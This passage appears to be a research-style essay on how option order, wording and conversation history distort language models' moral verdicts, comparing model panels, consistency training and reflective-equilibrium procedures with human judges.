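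A model that can pick out one of eight similar requests in half a million tokens may still miss the patient's refusal in the hospital file. A retrieval question specifies what to look for. When a doctor asks "May we operate?" without mentioning a refusal, the model must first recognize that a refusal would matter, and retrieval scores don't measure that ability.

Comparing precedents is more like the tasks that models still fail. Push, Drop and Switch share most of their facts, and the disagreement is about the few that differ. A collection of two hundred such cases would include many that are nearly alike, and a principle that fits 199 of them may fail because of a single detail in the last. A model can write a short program to sort words, but not one to decide whether two killings are relevantly alike. But moral cases have meaning and structure that random letter strings lack, and the results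 with real documents suggest that this may make them easier to tell apart.

A simple, direct test would be to put the refusal on page 1, page 30 or page 60 of otherwise identical files and record the model's verdicts. Researchers could then ask the model whether the patient had refused. If it answered correctly but still approved the operation, the error would lie in how it weighed the refusal, while a wrong answer would mean it had missed the refusal.

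### How this differs from a tired judge

Judges tire the longer they work, though fatigue may affect them less than the court studies suggest. A model's difficulty depends instead on the text it is given, so the model is exactly the same for its ten-thousandth case of the day as for its first, provided each starts in a fresh context. Even within one conversation, carryover doesn't build up as tiredness would, since Temkit found about the same shift after 5 earlier turns as after 50.

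*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) complicates this comparison. It studied models that carry out long tasks in many steps and tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. Performance declined as the number of steps grew, and trimming the context made performance worse because it removed the model's own earlier reasoning. The decline was geometric, which can occur without anything like tiredness. If every step has the same 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, only about 37% of tasks survive 100 steps.

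A fresh context therefore works well for a queue of separate cases, but it can harm a single inquiry whose later steps depend on earlier ones. It also doesn't help when a single case is long. The people at risk from a model are therefore those with the longest files, rather than those heard late in the session, as with a tired judge.

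## Which corrections work, and what do they leave behind?

The distortions have different causes, so no single correction removes them all. The table compares five corrections with the nearest things people can do.

| Correction | What it removes | What remains | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh context for each case | Carryover | Biases from the options and wording, missed facts in long cases | A new judge for each case |
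| Averaging over orders and wordings | Biases that push equally in opposite directions | The dependence of each single verdict on its form | Randomised order |
| Repeating the same prompt | Chance | Any bias that the prompt triggers | Asking the same person again |
| A panel of different models | Errors that few members share | Errors that most members share | A jury |
| Training for consistency | The inconsistency that the training reduces | Consistent errors | Training in ethics |

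### Fresh contexts and mixed batches

Temkit recommends a fresh context wherever a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. A fresh context costs more because developers lose the savings from prompt caching, which reuses the processing of earlier text. But at Temkit's flip rate of 15%, conversation history would change about 1,500 of 10,000 verdicts.

As a cheaper alternative, Temkit suggests mixing good and bad items within one conversation. Three small models judged 21 items either in sorted order, from clearly good to clearly bad, or in mixed order. In the sorted conversations, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item, which Temkit attributes to the models' own earlier answers. But the items were also getting worse, so much of the rise may have been justified. Overall, only the mixed conversations differed detectably from the baseline (d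 = −0.46, versus −0.07 for the sorted ones), so mixing is not a proven remedy.

People can't start afresh in this way. A rest may relieve tiredness, but it doesn't erase the last case from memory, and the meal breaks in the American arraignment court had no visible effect. The closest equivalent is to use a new person for each case, which would be impractical for any court. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each participant judge a single debate between two AI systems, so that no earlier debate could influence the verdict.

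### What an average over orders means

How much an average over both orders reveals depends on whether the model's leaning is stronger than its bias. The table applies Huang's formula to a model as decisive as Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning (s = 0.03) and assumes a bias of 0.2 toward the first option.

| Stance on a course of action (θ) | Endorses it when it comes first | Endorses it when it comes second | Average |
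|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 97% | 98% |

When the model's leaning is clearly stronger than the pull of the order, both orders give the same verdict. When it is much weaker, the order determines every answer and the average is 50%, whether the model leans slightly or not at all. Huang's rating scales might in principle detect a stance of 0.05, but their results varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms of the question. A researcher who finds such a 50% average should report that the model has no firm verdict on the case.

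A change of answer when the options are reordered is a good sign of a near-tie only if the model is consistent on clear cases. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) asked two Gemma 4 models which of two arguments was better, using 15,000 pairs that people had already rated. The larger model, with 31 billion parameters, flipped its preference when the order changed on 16.6% of the pairs that people rated about equal, but on only 2.6% of those where people strongly preferred one argument. The smaller model, which they call 4B, flipped on 35.1% of the near-equal pairs and 22.7% of the clear ones. A flip is therefore much better evidence of a close call when it comes from the larger model. Both models rarely declared a tie, so their indecision showed up mostly as flips.

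Order effects make averages harder to interpret because carryover between cases is lopsided. In the Göttingen experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, people rated Switch 4.08 out of 6 when it came first and 2.68 when Push came first. The average of the two is 3.38, just on the disapproving side of the midpoint, but people who judged Switch alone gave it 4.45. Randomising the order, as experimenters usually do with people, doesn't recover the verdict they would have given to the case alone. It keeps one order from dominating the group's average, but each person's verdict still depends on the order they saw.

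Balancing the layout of the answers may not be enough either, because it doesn't remove a tendency to affirm like GPT-5.6 Luna's. Asking both whether the model approves and whether it opposes cancels this tendency in the average, provided the two questions really are opposites. Covering all the combinations takes eight versions of each question. Huang's whole study needed about 2,900 calls for each dilemma and configuration, but it was meant to measure the biases, not just cancel them.

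### Repeating the question can strengthen a bias

Taking the majority verdict from many identical prompts removes chance variation, but there may be little of it. In Temkit's pilot tests, 95.9% of the answers to a repeated question matched the most common answer.

Repetition can also make a bias worse, because a majority vote turns a moderate leaning into a near-certain verdict, whatever caused the leaning. If a model endorses a course of action 80% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the majority of 11 runs will endorse it 99% of the time in the first position and 8% in the second. The gap grows from 50 points to 91. To avoid this, researchers have to divide the repeats equally between the orders and wordings.

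Answers that stay the same across repeats aren't reliably correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both had usually given it consistently. The sample is small, but more repeats would not have exposed these errors.

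### How independent are different models?

Suppose five judges each give a distorted verdict 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority goes wrong only when at least three of them happen to err on the same case:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority errs about 6% of the time. If the judges are copies that always err together, the majority errs 20% of the time, so adding the other four doesn't reduce the error.

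Models on real panels make partly correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, the majority of a five-judge panel would be wrong about 11% of the time, if the judges sometimes all copied one another and otherwise answered independently.

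Kohli converts the correlation ρ into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes. When the nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46. Reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the correlation, so position bias probably did not cause it.

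Choosing models from different families gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 open-weight models by reading their judgments of true and false claims from their internal activity. With one reading method, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

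Their formula explains why. If two judges have the same error rate p, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two judges each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of cases both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate to 15% cuts that share to 6.8%. Making judges more accurate can therefore help more than making them more varied, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are also more correlated.

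Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That is only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have solved them. A vote can also discard correct answers that some models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

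### Panels on moral cases

All these studies used questions with agreed answers, so the exact figures may not apply to moral verdicts. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) did find that GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models had very similar moral profiles, which gave most weight to care and fairness.

Models with similar values can still disagree about particular cases. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 posts that human commenters on the Reddit forum had disagreed about most. Before seeing each other's answers, two models gave the same verdict on 53% to 66% of the posts, depending on the pair.

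A panel of models reduces order effects only to the extent that its members have different ones. In Huang's study, the Claude and Gemini models mostly leaned toward opposite positions. A mixed panel might cancel these leanings, but swapping the options is cheaper and more exact. A panel is most useful for catching biases that nobody has thought to counterbalance, but it can't catch those that most of its members share.

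A panel can also introduce a new order effect if the models see each other's verdicts. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of the posts when Claude answered first, but on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. When both models gave their verdicts before seeing each other's, GPT-4.1 later changed its own in only 3.1% of their debates. *MAEBE* (2025) reports that discussion can also make verdicts more extreme. Researchers should therefore collect all the verdicts before letting the models see each other's.

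Human panels seem more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but some of this advantage comes from the method's assumption that people answer each question independently. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of a weighted vote among people rose from 45.8% before they read a debate to 65.3% afterwards. Part of that gain came from the debate, which raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%. No way of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy.

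Even independent-minded people can share an order effect. If five judges all hear Push before Switch, their verdicts on Switch may all become harsher, and a majority vote won't correct that. They would have to hear the cases in different orders, which a court can't arrange if they sit together.

### Training a model to be consistent

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then compared them in pairs, in both orders. The training rewarded the arguments the model preferred and counted a comparison as a tie if the preference changed with the order. The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

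| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous case changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training halved the effect of option order but barely changed the model's tendency to side with whoever tells the story. The model also became more direct and more likely to accept the user's premises. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest available premise, the one in the prompt.

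Even the improvement in consistency did not carry over to comparing arguments written by people, where the trained model's preferences changed with the order on 38.5% of the pairs, up from 29.9%. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, cut the flips on ambiguous cases to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

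The evidence comes from one small model, and its training rewarded good arguments rather than stable verdicts. If stability were rewarded directly, a model could earn the reward by calling every act permissible.

### Do a model's moral rankings hold together?

Another kind of consistency is transitivity. If a judge rates lying worse than stealing and stealing worse than breaking a promise, the judge should also rate lying worse than breaking a promise. Otherwise, no ranking from worst to least bad can fit all the verdicts.

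In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and April 2026 with reasoning turned off. Each model compared violations of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, and chose the worse violation in each of the 21 possible pairs. The researchers used six groups of examples, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all.

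A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, but only 8 if the model had to make every choice with at least 90% probability. Wasson and colleagues call this structure partial and unstable. It is still far more structure than chance would produce, since random choices among seven principles form a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries.

The effect of order is more worrying. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. With one group of examples, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

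When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had clear, very similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call the result an artifact of averaging. That may be too dismissive, because averaging also cancels position bias and could reveal a real general tendency. But the tendency may partly reflect the examples, since people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in every group. A general tendency also doesn't determine the model's choice for any particular pair.

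### Is stability necessary for good judgment?

Wasson and colleagues describe transitivity as "necessary – but not sufficient" for a model to weigh moral values. If the seven principles always appeared in the same relative order, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and reversing the pairs would reverse the ranking. Grok's result looks much like this.

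Consistency can also hide mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims with their opposites, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which we can tell without an answer key. A model that accepts only the false claim is also wrong but doesn't contradict itself. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. Training a model to avoid contradictions could therefore remove this evidence of its errors without correcting them.

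Whether a judge must be stable depends on how good its judgment has to be. A perfect judge would never change a yes-or-no verdict because of the order of the options. If every case has one right answer, a judge's error rate is at least half its flip rate, because a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in one of the two orders. Training lowered this minimum from about 7% to about 3% for the Gemma model, but the model's true error rate could still have risen.

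A judge whose verdicts change with order can also be more accurate than one that is consistent. Suppose a judge decides 90% of cases correctly in each order, but gets different cases wrong in the two orders. Its verdicts flip on 20% of cases, yet it is correct far more often than a judge that gives the same verdicts in both orders and gets only 60% of them right. Flips also matter less when the alternatives are almost equally good than when one choice would be a serious wrong.

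## Can a machine that tests every case avoid dependence on order?

A moral principle covers many cases, and nobody can judge them all with a fresh mind. A philosopher judging her two-hundredth variant of the trolley problem is tired and remembers many of the earlier ones. A language model can judge each variant in a fresh context, under every wording and both orders of the answer options, for as many variants as the computing budget allows. If the order of cases distorts human ethics, the remedy seems to be a machine that judges every case separately and only then looks for principles that fit.

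Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) defended an early, related idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They argued that people fall short of their own moral standards because they lack the time and mental resources to gather and weigh the relevant facts. The software they imagined would go through all the options and be dispassionate and consistent, so the same moral criteria applied to the same facts would always produce the same advice. The user would supply the criteria. If the advice struck her as wrong, she would have a reason to revise her principles or her reaction to the case, which would help her toward reflective equilibrium.

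Others have since given AI a similar role. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to use it to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgment, with the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, thinks AI companies already do something like reflective equilibrium when they repeatedly adjust a model's behavior to fit written principles, but should revise the principles too. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* outlines a plan in which philosophers evaluate AI systems in order to create some that are better at philosophy than people are now.

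*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) analyzes the responses of twelve models to more than 300,000 invented scenarios that force a choice between values. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the written principles for model behavior were 5 to 13 times as common. Mass testing can evidently find where principles conflict or are too vague, but deciding which principle should give way is a separate task.

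### From verdicts to principles

If a model judges each case in a fresh context, its verdicts don't depend on the order of the cases, though they may still vary by chance. But a principle covers many cases, so anyone fitting principles to the verdicts has to compare cases, and which case comes first can then matter.

Suppose a judge firmly believes that Push is wrong and leans slightly toward thinking Switch is permissible. She considers one case at a time and adopts the simplest principle that fits. When a new case conflicts with her principle, she gives up a weak verdict but keeps a firm one.

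| | Push first | Switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Principle after one case | Never kill one to save five | Save the greater number |
| What gives way at the next case | Her weak verdict on Switch | The principle |
| Final principle | Never kill one to save five | Doctrine of Double Effect |
| Final verdict on Switch | Wrong | Permissible |
| Final verdict on Drop | Wrong | Wrong |

She ends up consistent either way, and judging Drop as well would not reveal the difference. Similarly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents rated Push and Switch alike more often when Push came first.

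A machine can avoid this problem by collecting both verdicts before it looks for a principle. It would then find that the Doctrine of Double Effect fits both and the ban fits only one. This is the best argument for separating the two steps. But separating them doesn't help the user of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor if the software learns her principles by asking her about a series of situations, as they suggest it might. Her answers could depend on the order of the questions, and the software would then apply the resulting rules consistently.

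### What happens when cases arrive one at a time

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities of ten judges who consider cases one at a time. A case is a string of answers to five yes/no questions about its features. A judge's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the maximum number of features in which another case can differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition. When the intuition conflicts with the principle, the judge can drop the intuition, change the principle or postpone the case. Judges never reopen a case they have decided.

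A smaller version with four questions shows how order matters. Suppose a judge's central case is YYYN and she tolerates one difference. She has yet to judge YYNY, about which she has no intuition, and NYYY, which she intuitively accepts.

If YYNY comes first, she rejects it because it differs from her central case in two features. To accept NYYY next, she has to change one feature of the central case, which gives either NYYN or YYYY. Choosing YYYY would also make her accept YYNY, which she has just rejected, so she must choose NYYN. If NYYY comes first, she is free to choose YYYY, and she then accepts YYNY. So YYNY, a case she has no intuition about, can get opposite verdicts depending on when she considers it.

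In the full simulations, judges who started with different principles ended with almost as many principles as there were judges. Judges who started with the same principle agreed more, but they also diverged as they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Seeing the cases in different orders increased the divergence, though sharing a starting principle did more to keep judges in agreement than sharing an order did.

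Baumgaertner and Lassiter don't let judges reopen cases, which guarantees that every judge reaches an equilibrium. This rule probably makes order matter more for their judges than it would for a machine, which can reopen cases. The rule resembles legal precedent, which they mention as a way for real judges to converge, though precedent can also preserve the influence of order.

### Fitting all the verdicts at once

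Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model in which nothing arrives late. It contains a fixed list of statements, such as "it is impermissible to shove the man off the bridge", and the logical relations between them. A person starts by accepting some of the statements and then looks for a theory, a small set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of theory and accepted statements:

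Z = α₁A + α₂S + α₃F

A measures how well the theory's consequences match the accepted statements. S is higher when a theory has few principles and many consequences. F measures how much of the starting view is kept. The weights on these three measures add up to one. The program picks the best theory for the current statements, then the best statements for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes.

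The program surveys the whole list at every step, so no case has priority over another. According to Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), the route taken can affect the end point in this model (path dependence) only when several options score equally well and the program picks one at random.

In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person accepts five statements, and each of two rival principles implies three of them and contradicts one of the other two. The two principles lead to equally good end points, and chance decides between them. If the person instead starts by rejecting one of the disputed statements, one principle wins outright. A single verdict can thus determine which principle the process ends with.

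Freivogel ran 26,000 simulations, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven statements and two starting views for each set. In 13,621 simulations, the program reached at least one full equilibrium, an optimal state in which the theory implies all the accepted statements and nothing else. Of these, 77% had only one such end point. But when two different starting views each led to a single end point, the end points matched in only 27% of pairs. In these simulations, then, the starting view affected the outcome more than chance along the way did.

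If the machine judges each case in a fresh context, its starting verdicts don't depend on the order of the cases. But rewording a case can change the verdict, and the fitting may preserve that difference. The percentages don't transfer to real ethics. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model and drew no general conclusion about performance, because the results depended so much on the number of statements and the weights.

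### A ban that needs no help from order

Freivogel also applies the model to a small trolley problem. The person starts with three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and a bystander must not shove a man in front of it. The only other statement on the list is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. The program ends with this statement as its sole principle and reverses the verdict on diverting the trolley.

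The result is the same ban that the judge in the table reached by starting with Push, but order played no part in it. The list of candidate principles included nothing like the Doctrine of Double Effect, which could have accounted for all three verdicts. Such a principle should have scored higher under the model's own criteria, because it is just as simple as the ban and preserves more of the starting view. Testing every case is therefore not enough if the candidates don't include the right principle.

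Someone also has to choose the weights. A machine that gives simplicity more weight will sacrifice more verdicts, and no number of cases can determine how much weight simplicity should get. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against treating such calculation as the whole of reflective equilibrium. Optimization searches for the best solution to a formally specified goal, whereas people using reflective equilibrium revise the substance of their principles and judgments as they go.

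### How many cases would a complete test need?

If fifteen yes/no features describe a case, such as whether the victim consents or whether the agent touches him, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible cases. Asking about each in eight balanced forms takes 262,144 calls, fewer than Huang made to study twenty dilemmas in depth, so collecting the verdicts is feasible. But each further feature doubles the number of cases. Brophy calls this a combinatorial explosion and considers it a weakness of older systems that rely on hand-written moral rules.

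The 32,768 cases form about 537 million pairs. A machine could compare only cases that differ in one feature, as Push and Drop do. There are 15 × 2¹⁴ = 245,760 such pairs, which is manageable. But a feature may matter only in combination with another, and then the machine would need more complicated comparisons.

Trying every order is infeasible. Ten cases can come in 3,628,800 orders, and the number of orders for all 32,768 cases has more than 130,000 digits.

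A machine would not need to choose an order if it could consider every case at once. But at only 100 tokens per case, the descriptions alone would fill about 3.3 million tokens, over three times what the largest current models accept, and models have trouble combining facts scattered across much shorter texts. The model would have to read the cases in batches, so it would still need an order. The formal approach is also limited, because a realistic application of reflective equilibrium can involve over a hundred statements, as Freivogel notes. Since a person can accept, reject or ignore each one, there are more than 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many to search.

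An ordinary statistical program could avoid both problems. It would fit a weight for each feature to all 32,768 verdicts, and the order of the verdicts would not affect the result. But someone would have to choose the features and the form of the principle in advance. If nobody had listed "the death is the means of the rescue" as a feature, the program could not arrive at the Doctrine of Double Effect.

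### Can a language model find the most coherent set of verdicts?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no fixed list of principles and connects it to reflective equilibrium. The method measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability a model assigns to the whole set when it gives each answer with the earlier ones in its context.

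The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made by choosing the most likely answer to each question separately. In one example, mayonnaise is less popular than mustard on burgers and less popular than ketchup on fries. But everyone who likes mayonnaise on one likes it on the other, so mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, at 30%, against 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Similarly, a model's separate verdicts on Switch and Push might not be the pair it rates most coherent.

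The coherence of a set has a single value only if the order of the answers makes no difference to it. For the trolley cases, this requires

P(Switch permissible) × P(Push wrong, given that answer) = P(Push wrong) × P(Switch permissible, given that answer)

and the same for the other combinations of answers. Qiu and colleagues call this the chain rule. It allows carryover, since one answer may make another more likely. But it rules out order effects. Averaged over the answers to Push, a model that obeys it must call Switch permissible just as often after Push as before it.

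Philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases clearly break this rule. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that language models satisfy it only approximately and that nobody knows how large the error is, though they expect it to be tolerable when the examples in the context are well mixed. Kang's survey experiment showed that the error can be enormous for a single pair of questions.

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent sets of answers by starting with any set, picking one question at random, and having the model answer it again given all its other answers. They repeat this many times. If the chain rule holds and the process can reach every set, the starting answers eventually stop mattering, and the process visits a set more often the more coherent it is.

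A machine may take a long time to find the most coherent set of principles and verdicts. Suppose its current set contains the ban on killing one to save five and the verdict that Switch is wrong. Changing only the verdict creates a conflict with the ban, and changing only the ban leaves the verdict without support. A search that accepts only improvements would keep both, even if replacing them with the Doctrine of Double Effect and the verdict that Switch is permissible would be more coherent overall. Random resampling can escape by passing through a less coherent set, but Qiu and colleagues warn that it can get stuck in a narrow range of answers if its settings favor coherence too strongly too soon.

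### Sampling orders and reporting several end points

A researcher can't try every order but can try a random sample, and the sample need not be large. If at least 5% of all orders lead to a certain end point, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including one of them, however many orders there are. A sample that size would probably miss an end point reached by only one order in ten thousand.

Beisbart and colleagues ask whether it would be better to follow every branch at a tie than to pick one at random, and Freivogel examined the different end points the branches led to. With a language model, a researcher could similarly rerun the fitting in fresh contexts, with the cases in a new order each time, and report every resulting set of principles.

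Suppose 70 of 100 orders lead to the Doctrine of Double Effect and 30 to the ban. The 70% measures how often the procedure reaches the doctrine, not how likely the doctrine is to be true. The split also shows that a single run would have hidden a rival that fits the verdicts well enough for the procedure to stop there. Brophy suggests comparing rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. Freivogel accepts that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but thinks that people who reach drastically different end points should treat the difference as a reason to re-examine them.

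The list of end points may be fairly short. Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting views in each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 of these views led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different equilibria. But in every set of arguments, each of the seven statements was accepted in at least one end point and denied in another, so a short list can still leave every individual question open. The researcher does learn which combinations of answers hold together and which cases separate them.

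### Do more cases help when the deciding ones are near-ties?

The ban and the Doctrine of Double Effect both condemn Push, Drop and any other case in which one person's death is the means of saving five. Ten thousand more such cases would give no reason to prefer one principle to the other. The evidence has to come from cases like Switch, where the two principles give different verdicts. Strong considerations conflict in these cases, so a model will often be nearly tied between verdicts, which is when its answer depends most on the form of the question.

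Verdicts only slightly better than chance can identify the right principle if there are enough of them. Suppose a model judges each deciding case correctly only 55% of the time, and its errors are independent. The majority of its verdicts will support the right principle about 84% of the time with 101 cases and 99.9% of the time with 1,001. This gives the model an advantage over a philosopher who relies on a handful of famous examples.

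But if a bias common to all the cases lowers the model's accuracy to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time with 101 cases and almost never with 1,001. Such a bias is plausible here because saving the five requires someone to act in every case, and Cheung and colleagues found that models favor inaction more strongly than people do. Balancing the wording would not remove this preference. The machine can't simply correct for it either, because the principles are supposed to help settle whether it is a distortion or a sound moral view.

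One response is to discard verdicts that change with the order or wording, but that would favor some moral theories over others. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, observes that trusting plausible general principles over verdicts on particular cases makes standard forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their outcomes, much easier to defend. It makes complex principles about when one may harm people much harder to defend, since these draw much of their support from fine distinctions between cases. Trusting general principles need not favor consequentialism, however. In Freivogel's trolley example, a simple ban on killing overrode the verdict on diverting the trolley.

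It would be better to keep the unstable verdicts and give them less weight. Beisbart and colleagues' model treats all of a person's commitments as equally firm, but they say weights would be easy to add. A machine could estimate the weights by measuring how strongly it favors one verdict in each case across balanced forms of the question. A near-tie would then count for little against a firm verdict, and the judge could use the finished principle to decide the near-tie instead of using the near-tie to shape the principle.

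If the firm verdicts fit two principles equally well, the judge has to look beyond particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls counted judgments at every level of generality as considered judgments, so a person may also ask which principle is more plausible in itself. A model can answer that question too, but its answer needs to be checked for the effects of order and wording, just as its verdict on a case does.
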